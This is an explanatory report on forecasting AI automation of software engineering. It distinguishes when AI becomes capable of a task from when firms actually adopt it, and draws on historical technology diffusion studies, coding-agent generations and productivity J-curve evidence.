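# Forecasting AI Automation of Software Work: Separating What AI Can Do from When Firms Adopt It

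## Why ability and use arrive at different dates

Since 2022, software engineers have handed a growing part of their work designing, writing, testing and maintaining programs to AI systems. These systems are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code and can produce new code on request. Many forecasts now address how far this will go and how soon, usually in a form like "AI will write most code by such a year". Such a forecast combines two questions: when AI systems will be able to do the work, and how long organisations will take to use them and benefit from them.

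Suppose that in March 2027 an AI company releases a model that can fix most of the bugs in ordinary business software for less than an engineer's time would cost. A large bank has thousands of such bugs, but its lawyers have to approve the contract, its security staff won't let source code leave the bank until the vendor meets their conditions, and nobody put the tool in that year's budget. The bank's engineers don't give the model most of their bug reports until March 2029. Even then customers notice little, because the bank still updates its app four times a year and the same six people still check every change first. The bank reorganises the checking, and in 2030 fixes start to reach customers sooner.

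AI automated bug fixing in 2027 if we measure ability, in 2029 if we measure use at this bank, and in 2030 if we measure what the bank produces. Two forecasters who said 2027 and 2030 could both be right, and could argue for a long time without noticing it.

### Capability date, adoption lag and diffusion

The capability date is the date when an AI system that someone could use is first able to do a stated kind of software work at a stated reliability and cost. The date depends heavily on the reliability and cost chosen. A model that fixes half of all bugs may come years before one that fixes 99% of them, and a system that needs $5,000 of computing per bug is of no interest to most employers. The system also has to exist. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used a looser standard when they surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They counted a task as feasible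 if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, should it choose to. A task can be feasible in that sense well before its capability date. Like the capability date, the survey's question about machines outperforming human workers excluded adoption, with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The adoption lag is the time between the capability date and the date when a stated share of organisations, or of work, uses the ability. For most of the bug reports at the invented bank, the lag is two years. For half of all banks, it might be one year or six, so the lag has no definite length unless the share is stated. Economists often measure the lag differently. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, measures the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, so its lags don't carry over directly to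 a forecast about firms.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. It results from many separate decisions like the bank's, and a better technology does not necessarily spread faster. Fink and colleagues list rigid institutions, missing infrastructure, habit and badly aligned incentives among the things that hold back even a plainly superior technology.

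### What counts as using AI

"Use" is as ambiguous as "automate". Managers at the invented bank might buy licences for every engineer in early 2028, giving them all access. Most engineers try the tool once or twice over the following months, which is use in some sense. A year later it handles most of their bug reports. Later still, perhaps, they let it work through the queue overnight, unsupervised. Each stage has its own date, and a headline about banks "using AI" would fit any of them except, arguably, the purchase.

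Economists call the share of potential users who have adopted a technology the extensive margin, and how heavily those adopters use it the intensive margin. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) extends this scale at both ends, with four roughly nested layers: what AI can do, what vendors have made available in a usable product, what workers use, and what workers delegate. The paper defines delegation as building the AI into a workflow, with written instructions for a task it will carry out repeatedly. A single chat message shows much less commitment, because it may come from someone who relies on the tool every day or from someone who was only curious.

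Surveys tend to count even shallow use of AI as adoption. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that the consulting firm McKinsey counts an organisation as using AI if it does so in at least one business function. A company whose marketing department drafts emails with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one that gives its whole bug queue to AI.

How closely people supervise an AI agent is partly a matter of choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended if its tasks are simple and well defined. The amount of supervision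 at a firm is therefore only weak evidence of whether the agent could manage alone.

### How software gets made

Writing code is one stage in a longer process. It begins with a specification: somebody describes what the software should do, or what is wrong with it. On GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code, this description often takes the form of an "issue", which the team discusses and then assigns to a developer. The developer writes or edits code, runs it and tests it. From there, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe a typical sequence:

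- The developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, which the team can later reverse if it causes trouble.
- When the work on the issue is complete, the developer opens a pull request, a bundle of changes submitted for review.
- Other developers read the changes, ask for corrections and eventually merge them into the main version of the project.
- The team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that it makes available to users.

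Each stage combines many units from the one before. Lines make up files, files go into commits, commits go into pull requests, and a release may contain hundreds of pull requests. Estimates of automation therefore depend heavily on which stage is measured. An AI system could write every line in a project while people still decided what to build, whether each change was safe and when to ship it.

### Three generations of coding tools

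The tools began with the innermost step of this sequence and have worked outward. Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Demirer and colleagues call Copilot the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a language model. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many developers also started pasting code into chatbots and copying the answers back. This became easier in September 2023, when Copilot and a rival, Cursor, put the chat inside the code editor.

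Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run code and correct themselves to complete a programming task, were a bigger step. Interactive agents spread from early 2025. The developer describes a task, then watches and approves as the agent navigates the project, changes several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Autonomous agents work alone until they finish. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and it works on a cloud computer and submits a draft pull request.

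The distinction between interactive and autonomous agents has since become less clear. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, and the difference now lies mostly in the size of the task and how closely the developer follows along. Each generation of tools does cover more of the process than the last. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. An interactive agent also edits across files and can help a person prepare commits and pull requests, while an autonomous agent produces the commits and pull requests itself. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, none of the three takes over the release.

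### Amodei's ladder of milestones

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remarked that AI was already "almost there" for software engineering. His interviewer asked by what metric. Amodei's answer, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, was a series of milestones:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from end to end, including compiling, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
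4. AI does all of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and complained that people took his March 2025 forecast of it to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their engineers.

The share of code that AI writes is a weak guide to how much more engineers can produce. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on specifications, testing, review and meetings. Suppose also that every line takes equally long to write, and that instructing the AI and checking its work take no time, which is generous. If AI writes 90% of the lines, 73% of the original work remains, and the engineer can produce 1/0.73, or about 1.37 times as much. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share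 of time that part took. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the gain from 90% AI-written code at much less than tenfold, and probably less than double.

Amodei said that going from AI writing 90% of lines to all of them makes a big difference to productivity, but on the same assumptions it raises the multiple only from 1.37 to 1.43. He could still be right. The last tenth of the lines may be the hardest and take up most of the coding time, or an engineer who never has to step in may be able to run several agents at once. Nobody could tell which from the AI share of code, meaning the fraction of new code that AI writes.

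This milestone counts end-to-end tasks instead, and these face different obstacles. An agent that sets up a computing cluster needs passwords and permissions as well as skill, and someone in security at the invented bank has to grant them. The bank might therefore stay below this milestone for years even if it has a perfectly capable model.

Amodei thinks engineers would still have work even if AI did all of their current tasks, because they could move to higher-level work such as managing the AI systems. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so the same labour yields ten times the output. He draws a parallel with farming, where employment declined steeply only once machines did nearly everything.

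The fall in demand for engineers depends on what employers and their customers want, and is not an ability of AI systems. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in May, Amodei said companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they have. If cheaper software makes customers want much more of it, total demand for engineers could hold steady or even grow. Economists call this kind of effect Jevons' paradox. Testing a model's coding skill can't determine how strong the effect will be.

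Amodei thinks the industry is moving through these milestones very fast, and they may be months apart, but the definitions don't guarantee that. The obstacle to reaching the next milestone is sometimes a missing skill, sometimes a security department and sometimes the market for software, so quick progress past one milestone is poor evidence about the next. The dates also differ from company to company. Amodei described how a startup adopts a tool right away, while a large company with 3,000 developers must first complete legal review and security and compliance checks, have its executives justify spending $50 million, and then plan the rollout.

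A forecaster therefore has to name the milestone, say where it will happen, and specify whether AI will be able to do the work or will actually be doing it. Amodei's forecast at Davos in January 2026 shows why these details matter. Fortune (2026) reported his forecast that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This forecast is about end-to-end tasks, so checking it against the share of lines of code written by AI would test a different prediction. "Handling" could also mean either that a model exists which can do the work or that companies across the industry have handed the work over.

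### Who needs the dates kept apart

An employer planning its hiring for 2029 cares mostly about when its own staff can hand work over to AI. It cannot control when AI becomes able to do the work, but it causes a good part of the delay before its staff use it, and it can start the legal and security work early.

The lag between ability and use gives governments time to prepare. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years, but gave one to five years for the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, because some firms adopt slowly. In his view, slow diffusion only delays the disruption. A government that watches only employment figures could lose most of that time before it saw any effect, and Amodei noted that governments lack detailed and frequent data on which firms and industries have adopted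 AI.

Forecasters can underestimate AI by taking slow uptake at banks as a sign of weak models, or overestimate it by taking a high share of AI-written lines as a sign that AI can do an engineer's whole job. AI companies are a special case because they employ software engineers to build AI. If coding tools speed up AI research, they do it through use inside a few laboratories, so the rest of the economy could adopt the tools a decade later without slowing that research much.

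Anthropic's spending plans depend on the distinction between ability and use, because it must commit to data centres a year or two before it needs them. Amodei told Patel that he was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive but much less so about when the revenue would follow. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year, and two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei said that if the company bought computing power on that scale and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, and that misjudging the timing of growth by a single year would be enough to bankrupt it.

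## Adoption curves and how long past technologies took

The best-known study of how a technology spreads is about hybrid corn, which is made by crossing specially bred parent lines. It yielded about 15 to 20% more than the varieties American farmers had planted before. Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn land with it in 1935 and 90% in 1940, but Georgia's farmers planted very little of it until the late 1940s.

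Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, showed that southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late mostly because suitable seed was not yet available. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season does badly in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and the South had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s. Griliches separated this lag in availability from the lag in acceptance. In this report's terms, each region had its own capability date, and only the delay after that date was an adoption lag.

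### Start, speed and ceiling

Griliches plotted the share of corn land under hybrids for each of 31 states and found the same S-shape nearly everywhere. He summarised each state's data with a logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here P(t) is the share reached at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The midpoint m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed of growth. Growth is proportional to both the current share and the distance left to the ceiling, so it is slow at both ends and fastest at m.

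The formula gives the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, 1 + exp(−k(t − m)) equals 10, so exp(−k(t − m)) equals 9 and t = m − ln(9)/k. At 90%, the same steps give t = m + ln(9)/k. The rise therefore takes 2 × ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k. If k is 1 per year, that is about four years and five months, and halving k doubles it.

Griliches took the year when a state reached 10% of its ceiling as its start. His estimates for two states, with the last two rows worked out from the formula, are:

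| | Iowa | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Start (10% of ceiling) | 1935.7 | 1947.9 |
| Speed, k | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling, K | 100% | 80% |
| Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Date at 90% of ceiling | 1940.0 | 1956.7 |

Georgia reached 90% of its ceiling for hybrid corn use almost 17 years after Iowa did. About 12 of those years came from Georgia's later start, and only four and a half from slower acceptance by its farmers. Someone who looked only at how much hybrid corn Georgia grew could mistakenly attribute the whole delay to the farmers.

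Griliches used planting to measure when hybrids became available, and he dated the start from when farmers reached the 10% mark. He checked this against yield trials and found that hybrids had clearly outperformed the old varieties about two years earlier, on average. His start date therefore already includes some adoption lag. A forecaster who dated an AI ability from the year a tenth of firms used it would make the same mistake, and would make firms look quicker to adopt it than they were.

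Profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. Seed companies went first to districts with dense corn acreage, where each salesman could sell more. Farmers switched faster where yields were already high, since a 15% gain adds more corn to a big harvest than to a small one. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the land on the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, because the seed didn't pay on the poorer ground.

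### Imitation

A logistic curve describes the S-shape but doesn't explain why firms don't all switch at once. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) studied twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads and proposed an explanation. In its model, the share of remaining firms that adopt in a given period grows with the share that already have. Economists often compare this to an infection. Adopters pass on what they know, so adoption is slow at first because few firms can spread the word, and it slows again when few are left to hear it.

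Mansfield studied how quickly twelve innovations spread among large firms. The time until half the large firms in an industry had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8, according to Stokey's (2020) survey, *Technology Diffusion*. Innovations spread faster if they paid back their cost quickly by the industry's standards, and more slowly if they required a large investment relative to a firm's assets. The statistical fit was almost perfect, but that is less impressive given that Mansfield estimated six coefficients from twelve data points. Stokey also notes that one outlier, tin cans, affects the size of the coefficients but not their signs.

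Those times count a firm as an adopter from its first use, but it might take many more years to convert fully. Mansfield later studied 30 American railroads that switched from steam to diesel locomotives. Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that more than 70% of them took over eight years to complete the change, and a tenth took over 14. Mansfield noted in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that firms that began late tended to convert faster once they had started.

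The infection model has trouble with the very first adopters, who have nobody to copy. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, dealt with this by adding a second source of adoption:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. The left side is therefore the rate at which people who haven't yet bought are buying. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of this rate that doesn't depend on previous buyers. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how strongly previous buyers influence new ones. If p is zero, the equation gives a logistic curve with speed q.

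*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives averages for developed countries of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. With those values, people who have not yet bought do so at a rate of 0.1% a year at launch and about 26% a year once half the market has bought. New purchases peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about 12. If p is 0.01 instead, they peak after about seven and a half years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on p, which has to be estimated from the first few buyers, when there is very little data.

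Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and got good predictions of when sales peaked. But the model covers only first purchases by people who will all eventually buy, and doesn't include how much they use the product afterwards.

The sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) groups people by when they adopt a technology. The first 2.5% are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters, followed by an early and a late majority of 34% each and finally 16% who are laggards. Rogers got these percentages by dividing a bell curve at fixed numbers of standard deviations from the average adoption date, so they are the same for every technology and can't be used to predict how fast a new one will spread. His account of how people learn about innovations is more useful here. The first users get their information from outside their own circle, then become an example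 for less expert peers, who want to see the innovation work for someone like them.

Griliches thought that such social factors affected which farmers adopted hybrid corn first, but varied too little between regions to explain why Iowa adopted it before Alabama. Rural sociologists strongly disagreed, arguing that adoption depended on whether hybrids fitted the way people already farmed. Griliches replied that a poor fit makes an innovation less profitable. Each side claimed victory among its own members, according to David (2003) in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*.

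### Firms for which it doesn't pay yet

David's more basic objection was that firms may hold out because adopting wouldn't yet benefit them. In the infection model, it would benefit them, and only ignorance stops them. Suppose every firm is fully informed about a coding tool that costs $300,000 a year in security reviews and administration, whatever the firm's size, and saves $3,000 a year per engineer. Firms with more than 100 engineers should buy it and smaller ones should not. If the fixed cost falls to $150,000, firms with between 50 and 100 engineers should buy it too, even though they have learned nothing new about the tool's benefits.

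This is a threshold model, in which a firm adopts a technology once the benefit exceeds the firm's own cost. David developed it to explain why farmers in the Midwest took so long to buy mechanical reapers before the Civil War. A reaper paid for itself only on a farm with enough grain to cut, and the necessary acreage fell as the machine became cheaper relative to labour and as its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, improved it. If many farms are mid-sized and few are very large or very small, a steadily falling threshold produces an S-curve. With a suitable distribution of farm sizes, the curve is exactly logistic. Its speed then depends on how fast the threshold falls and how much farms differ in size, and, as David points out, does not measure how profitable the machine is.

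Tractors seem to fit the threshold model well. They came on the market in 1910, but farmers bought very few before 1920, and adoption then continued until about 1960. Tractor prices fell most steeply before 1920, yet sales did not surge. In work described by Stokey, Manuelli and Seshadri attribute much of the later surge to wages, which were flat until the mid-1930s and then rose steeply, making it more valuable to save labour. Farmers who still used horses in 1925 may have known all about tractors but not yet found them worth buying.

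The two models can fit the same data equally well and still lead to opposite recommendations. Demonstrations and training will speed up adoption if firms are waiting because they haven't seen AI work, but if the tool isn't yet profitable for them, only a cheaper or better one will. An S-curve of AI use alone therefore can't show whether firms are slow or the AI isn't good enough for them yet.

Firms may also delay adoption because they expect the technology to improve. In a version of the model that David built with Trond Olsen, a firm compares the profit it would lose by waiting a little longer with what it would save as the machine gets cheaper. This reason for waiting is weaker with AI subscriptions, because the customer doesn't own anything that loses value, but it still applies to a firm about to spend a year redesigning its work around one tool.

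### Lags between countries

Cross-country studies cover far more technologies, but their measurements are much cruder. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31. Lags vary widely around these averages, and in Comin and Mestieri's estimates the lag at the 90th percentile is ten times the lag at the 10th.

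Comin and Mestieri separated when a technology arrives in a country from how much people there use it. When a measure such as telephone lines relative to national income is plotted over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape. Later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and lighter use shifts it down. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones.

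Adoption lags have become much shorter, falling from an average of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000, according to Fink and colleagues. Part of the drop may be an artefact, since nobody can yet have observed a 40-year lag for something invented in 2005. But the trend appears in older data too. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries converged three times as fast in their use of technologies developed since 1925 as in their use of earlier ones. They also found that technologies did not follow a logistic curve when measured by intensity of use, so the curve may apply only to counts of adopters.

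People in many countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, so the lag before it reached them was close to zero. The part of this research that applies to AI is depth of use, where the findings are much less encouraging. Fink and colleagues estimate that depth of use in developing economies is still about half that in advanced ones, although they see early signs of convergence for technologies from after 2000.

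### Generative AI so far

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI two years after ChatGPT came out. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, overall use of generative AI had spread faster than that of the personal computer or the internet, but use at work had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

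In the same researchers' August 2025 survey, overall use of generative AI was about 55%, but workers were using it in only about 6% of all working hours. Someone who has only tried a chatbot counts as a user, while the share of hours rises only as people use AI for more of their work. Both figures are over a year old and have probably risen since.

Comparisons with hybrid corn depend on whether adoption means the share of people who use a technology or how much they use it. Almost no farmer planted all his land with hybrids the first time, so the share of farmers who had tried them ran well ahead of the share of land. Griliches measured the share of land, and the closest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours spent using it. That share was 6% for American workers in August 2025, about where Iowa's cornfields were in 1935. The headline adoption figure would put them past the midpoint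 of the curve. This comparison doesn't establish whether hours of use will follow Iowa's path over the next five years.

Hours of use are also a flawed measure of adoption, because as agents improve, AI could do more of the work while people spend less time using it. An engineer who gives an autonomous agent a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning has used AI for perhaps ten minutes.

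Surveys of firms give even lower numbers. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 3.7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did two years later. Late in 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead, and the share rose to about 17%. Most of that jump comes from the new question, because firms can't have changed so much in a few weeks. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, so a plumbing company with two employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. And the manager who answers the survey may not know how employees use chatbots.

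The AI adoption rate for late 2025 depends on what is counted. Over half of Americans used AI, about a sixth of firms did, and people used it in about 6% of working hours. These figures cover the whole economy, and software developers are among the heaviest users of AI, so none of them is a good estimate for coding.

### How far the comparison holds

All but one of Mansfield's twelve innovations required heavy new equipment. A coding agent needs a subscription and the engineer's existing computer, which is a good reason to expect faster adoption than in steel or railroads. The heavy equipment is in the AI companies' data centres. Metcalfe notes that diffusion depends on suppliers' capacity as well as on demand, so a shortage of computing power could slow adoption at all firms at once.

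Hybrid corn is a closer match for AI tools, because the farmer only had to buy a different bag of seed. But David points out that the seed needed chemical fertiliser to give its full yield, and the fertiliser required tanks, more water and better weed control. Such extra investments also slowed the electrification of factories, and a cheap AI subscription doesn't remove the need for them.

Firms can also replace software faster than heavy machinery. A company that uses a coding agent can get the next model within days of its release, while a railroad with 500 steam engines had to retire them over many years. Corn farmers had some of the same advantage, because they bought seed every year and could switch to the newest hybrid. The adoption lag for a new AI ability may therefore be much shorter at firms that already use the previous version. They have signed the contract and completed the security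 review, although they may still have to decide whether to let the new model work unsupervised.

However, rapid improvement makes the curves harder to interpret. The logistic formula assumes that speed and ceiling stay fixed, but Metcalfe argues that there is no particular reason to expect this. A technology improves as it spreads, partly because its users and makers learn from experience, and the old technology may improve in response. If AI use at banks doubles in a year, banks may have finally approved last year's model, or this year's model may be able to do twice as many of their tasks. The curve of AI use looks the same either way, so separating adoption from capability requires evidence of what the models could do at each date, not just a better-fitting curve.

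The historical record also favors technologies that succeeded. Every innovation in Mansfield's study eventually reached all the firms he followed, and hybrid corn became standard in American agriculture. Technologies that stalled at 5% adoption rarely become classic case studies, so we shouldn't assume from these examples that fast early adoption leads to widespread use.

The ceiling is especially hard to estimate from early data, because growth depends almost entirely on speed (k) until the curve starts to bend. If two technologies both start with 1% of users and have a k of 0.8, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other 40%, they reach 4.8% and 4.5% after two years, a difference few surveys could detect. After eight years, they reach 86% and 38%.

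Griliches had data on most of the rise in hybrid corn adoption and still found it difficult to estimate the ceilings. He tried different values on graph paper until the points formed a straight line, and dropped observations below 5% of the ceiling because their percentage errors could be very large. His 1957 estimates included ceilings of 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi and South Carolina. In 1960, he expected the South to level off at roughly 70 to 80%, and wrote that ceilings change with better hybrids, the market for corn and large changes in acreage.

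## Complementary investment and the slow reorganisation of firms

A firm can buy a technology, use it every day and still gain very little from it for years, because everything else in the firm suits the old technology. Complementary investment is the spending on processes, skills, software and organisation that a firm needs to make before it benefits much from a new technology. In 1989, when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little, David's *Computer and Dynamo* compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Factories had bought electric motors for decades before they gained much from them.

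### Electric power in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove everything. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. When a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped until somebody repaired it.

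Factory owners first used electricity only to replace the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts as before. This saved some money where the mill could get cheap power from a distant river, but it didn't change how anyone worked.

From the mid-1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft. They lost less power to friction and could switch off a group that nobody was using. Unit drive came next and gave every machine its own motor. Owners no longer needed the shafts and belts, so they could arrange machines in the order a product passed through them. They could also build lighter, single-floor factories, since they no longer had to pack the machines around an engine.

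The largest gains therefore came from a new building. David argued that adoption was delayed because an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it, so the new layout spread only as fast as firms replaced their old plants. Devine notes that steam was also still the cheaper way to run a large plant in the early 1890s, so for big factories part of the delay came before the capability date.

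Electric motors made up most of the power capacity for driving machinery by 1920, and 78% of it by 1929. In the figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had fallen for four decades, then rose by half in the 1920s. Electrification doesn't explain all of these gains, because manufacturers were also adopting the moving assembly line. But the timing fits David's account, since most of the improvement came after electric motors already made up most of the capacity.

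David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, wrote that changes on this scale typically take "decades, rather than years". He added that a gain is not guaranteed, because firms may spend that time on ways of working that they later abandon.

### Why AT&T kept its operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, had a much narrower job to automate. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why automation took so long at a company that had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well.

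For the first few decades, automatic telephone switching wasn't good enough for big cities. AT&T tried it in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and didn't improve service. The company began recommending it for large cities in 1917, when its engineers expected it to cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80%. About 28 of the 89 years from invention to the end of the changeover therefore passed before the equipment was good enough for big cities, and slow adoption doesn't explain them.

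The other difficulty was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed each call, wrote the billing ticket, looked up numbers, and helped callers who were having trouble. Before AT&T could do without them, it needed new handsets, new directories, new ways to handle emergencies, mechanics to look after the equipment, and customers who were willing to dial. Telephone numbers also had to change, because callers were used to asking for a local exchange by name and then giving four digits, but a dial had only numbers on it. AT&T assigned letters to the numbers so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name.

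After 1919, much of the delay in adopting dial service came from the small size of many towns. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers already make over a billion pairs, so machines that saved a lot of money in Chicago saved very little in a village. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Small exchanges adopted it later, as the equipment improved or the towns grew, which fits the threshold model used above for grain farms.

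Feigenbaum and Gross contrast call switching with tasks that stand alone. A washing machine replaced washing by hand without changing how the rest of the household worked. Autocomplete is a bit like the washing machine, because the developer still reads every line and takes it through the usual steps. An autonomous agent is closer to the telephone switch, because a developer who writes a change also understands it, can answer a reviewer's questions and will remember it when something breaks six months later. A team that hands the writing to an agent has to get those things some other way.

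### The productivity J-curve

Economists measure productivity by comparing what firms produce with the labour and capital they use. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), argued that complementary investment distorts this measure, first downwards and then upwards. A simplified version of the argument starts from this equation:

Y + V = A × F(K, L, U)

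Y is the output statisticians count, and V is the complementary investment they miss, such as the time employees spend redesigning their work. K is capital, L is labour, and U is the stock of complementary investment the firm has built up. F describes how these inputs combine, and A is true productivity.

Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, but not the work firms do to reorganise. At first firms invest heavily in redesigning work, and since statisticians don't count this investment as output, productivity appears to fall. Later firms invest less and have a large stock of redesigned work processes. These processes raise output, and since statisticians don't count them as an input, productivity appears to grow faster than it does. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

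Suppose a software company has 100 engineers, who finish 100 features a year. In 2027 it buys a coding agent that makes them 5% faster that year and 10% faster from 2028. It also takes ten engineers off features for two years to write automated tests and reorganise the code so that the agent can do more. When they finish, the gain rises from 10% to 30%. If a year of an engineer's preparation is worth one feature, the figures are:

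| Year | Engineers on features | Engineers on preparation | Features finished | Measured change since 2026 | Change if preparation counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 2027 | 90 | 10 | 94.5 | −5.5% | +4.5% |
| 2028 | 90 | 10 | 99 | −1% | +9% |
| 2029 | 100 | 0 | 130 | +30% | +30% |

A manager who counted only features in 2027 would conclude that the agent had made the company less productive. In 2029 the same manager might credit the agent with the full 30% gain, although 20 points of it depend on the preparation. The preparation reduces output by 21.5 features over the first two years and adds 20 a year from 2029, so the company recovers the lost output early in 2030.

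An earlier study, published in 2002 by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, supports the idea that computers needed this kind of preparation. They compared American firms and found that computers were associated with higher productivity especially where firms had also reorganised work. These firms also tended to employ more skilled people. This doesn't prove that the reorganisation caused the gain, since well-run firms may be better at everything.

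### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve within individual firms. They used two US Census Bureau surveys that asked manufacturers about AI, covering 2017 and 2021. Both years predate ChatGPT, and AI here meant tools such as cameras that spot defects and software that schedules maintenance. About 23% of plants used any such AI in 2021.

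The researchers first compared about 28,500 plants, adjusting for size, industry, equipment and management. Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive. They then compared about 55,000 firms with their own past performance and found a loss of around 2% between 2012 and 2017 for the same difference in AI use.

A third method gave a loss of 44%. To separate the effect of AI from the kind of plant that chooses it, McElheran and colleagues used plant managers' answers about what was holding AI back. Plants whose managers didn't mention a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and produced about 6% less for a given number of workers. The method assumes AI explains that whole difference and multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, so any part of the difference that has another cause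 is multiplied too. The direction of the effect is therefore much more believable than its size. The researchers apply the estimate only to plants on the margin of adopting, about 3% of their sample.

The losses seem to reflect real disruption as well as missing statistics. By the third method, plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and roughly half of their loss came from dropping management routines that had worked, such as discussing performance figures with shop-floor employees. A software team could make a similar mistake if it let agents approve each other's changes, because colleagues also learn what the program does by reviewing code.

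The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each standard deviation of extra AI use, employment grew by an additional 0.8% and output per worker by an additional 0.3%. That productivity gain is far smaller than the earlier 2% loss, although the two figures measure productivity differently. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they probably overstate AI's benefits.

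### What executives reported in 2025

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives at American firms around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). They describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". The median large firm, with at least 500 employees, expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small firm expected to spend $12,500. Both amounts come to a few hundred dollars per employee.

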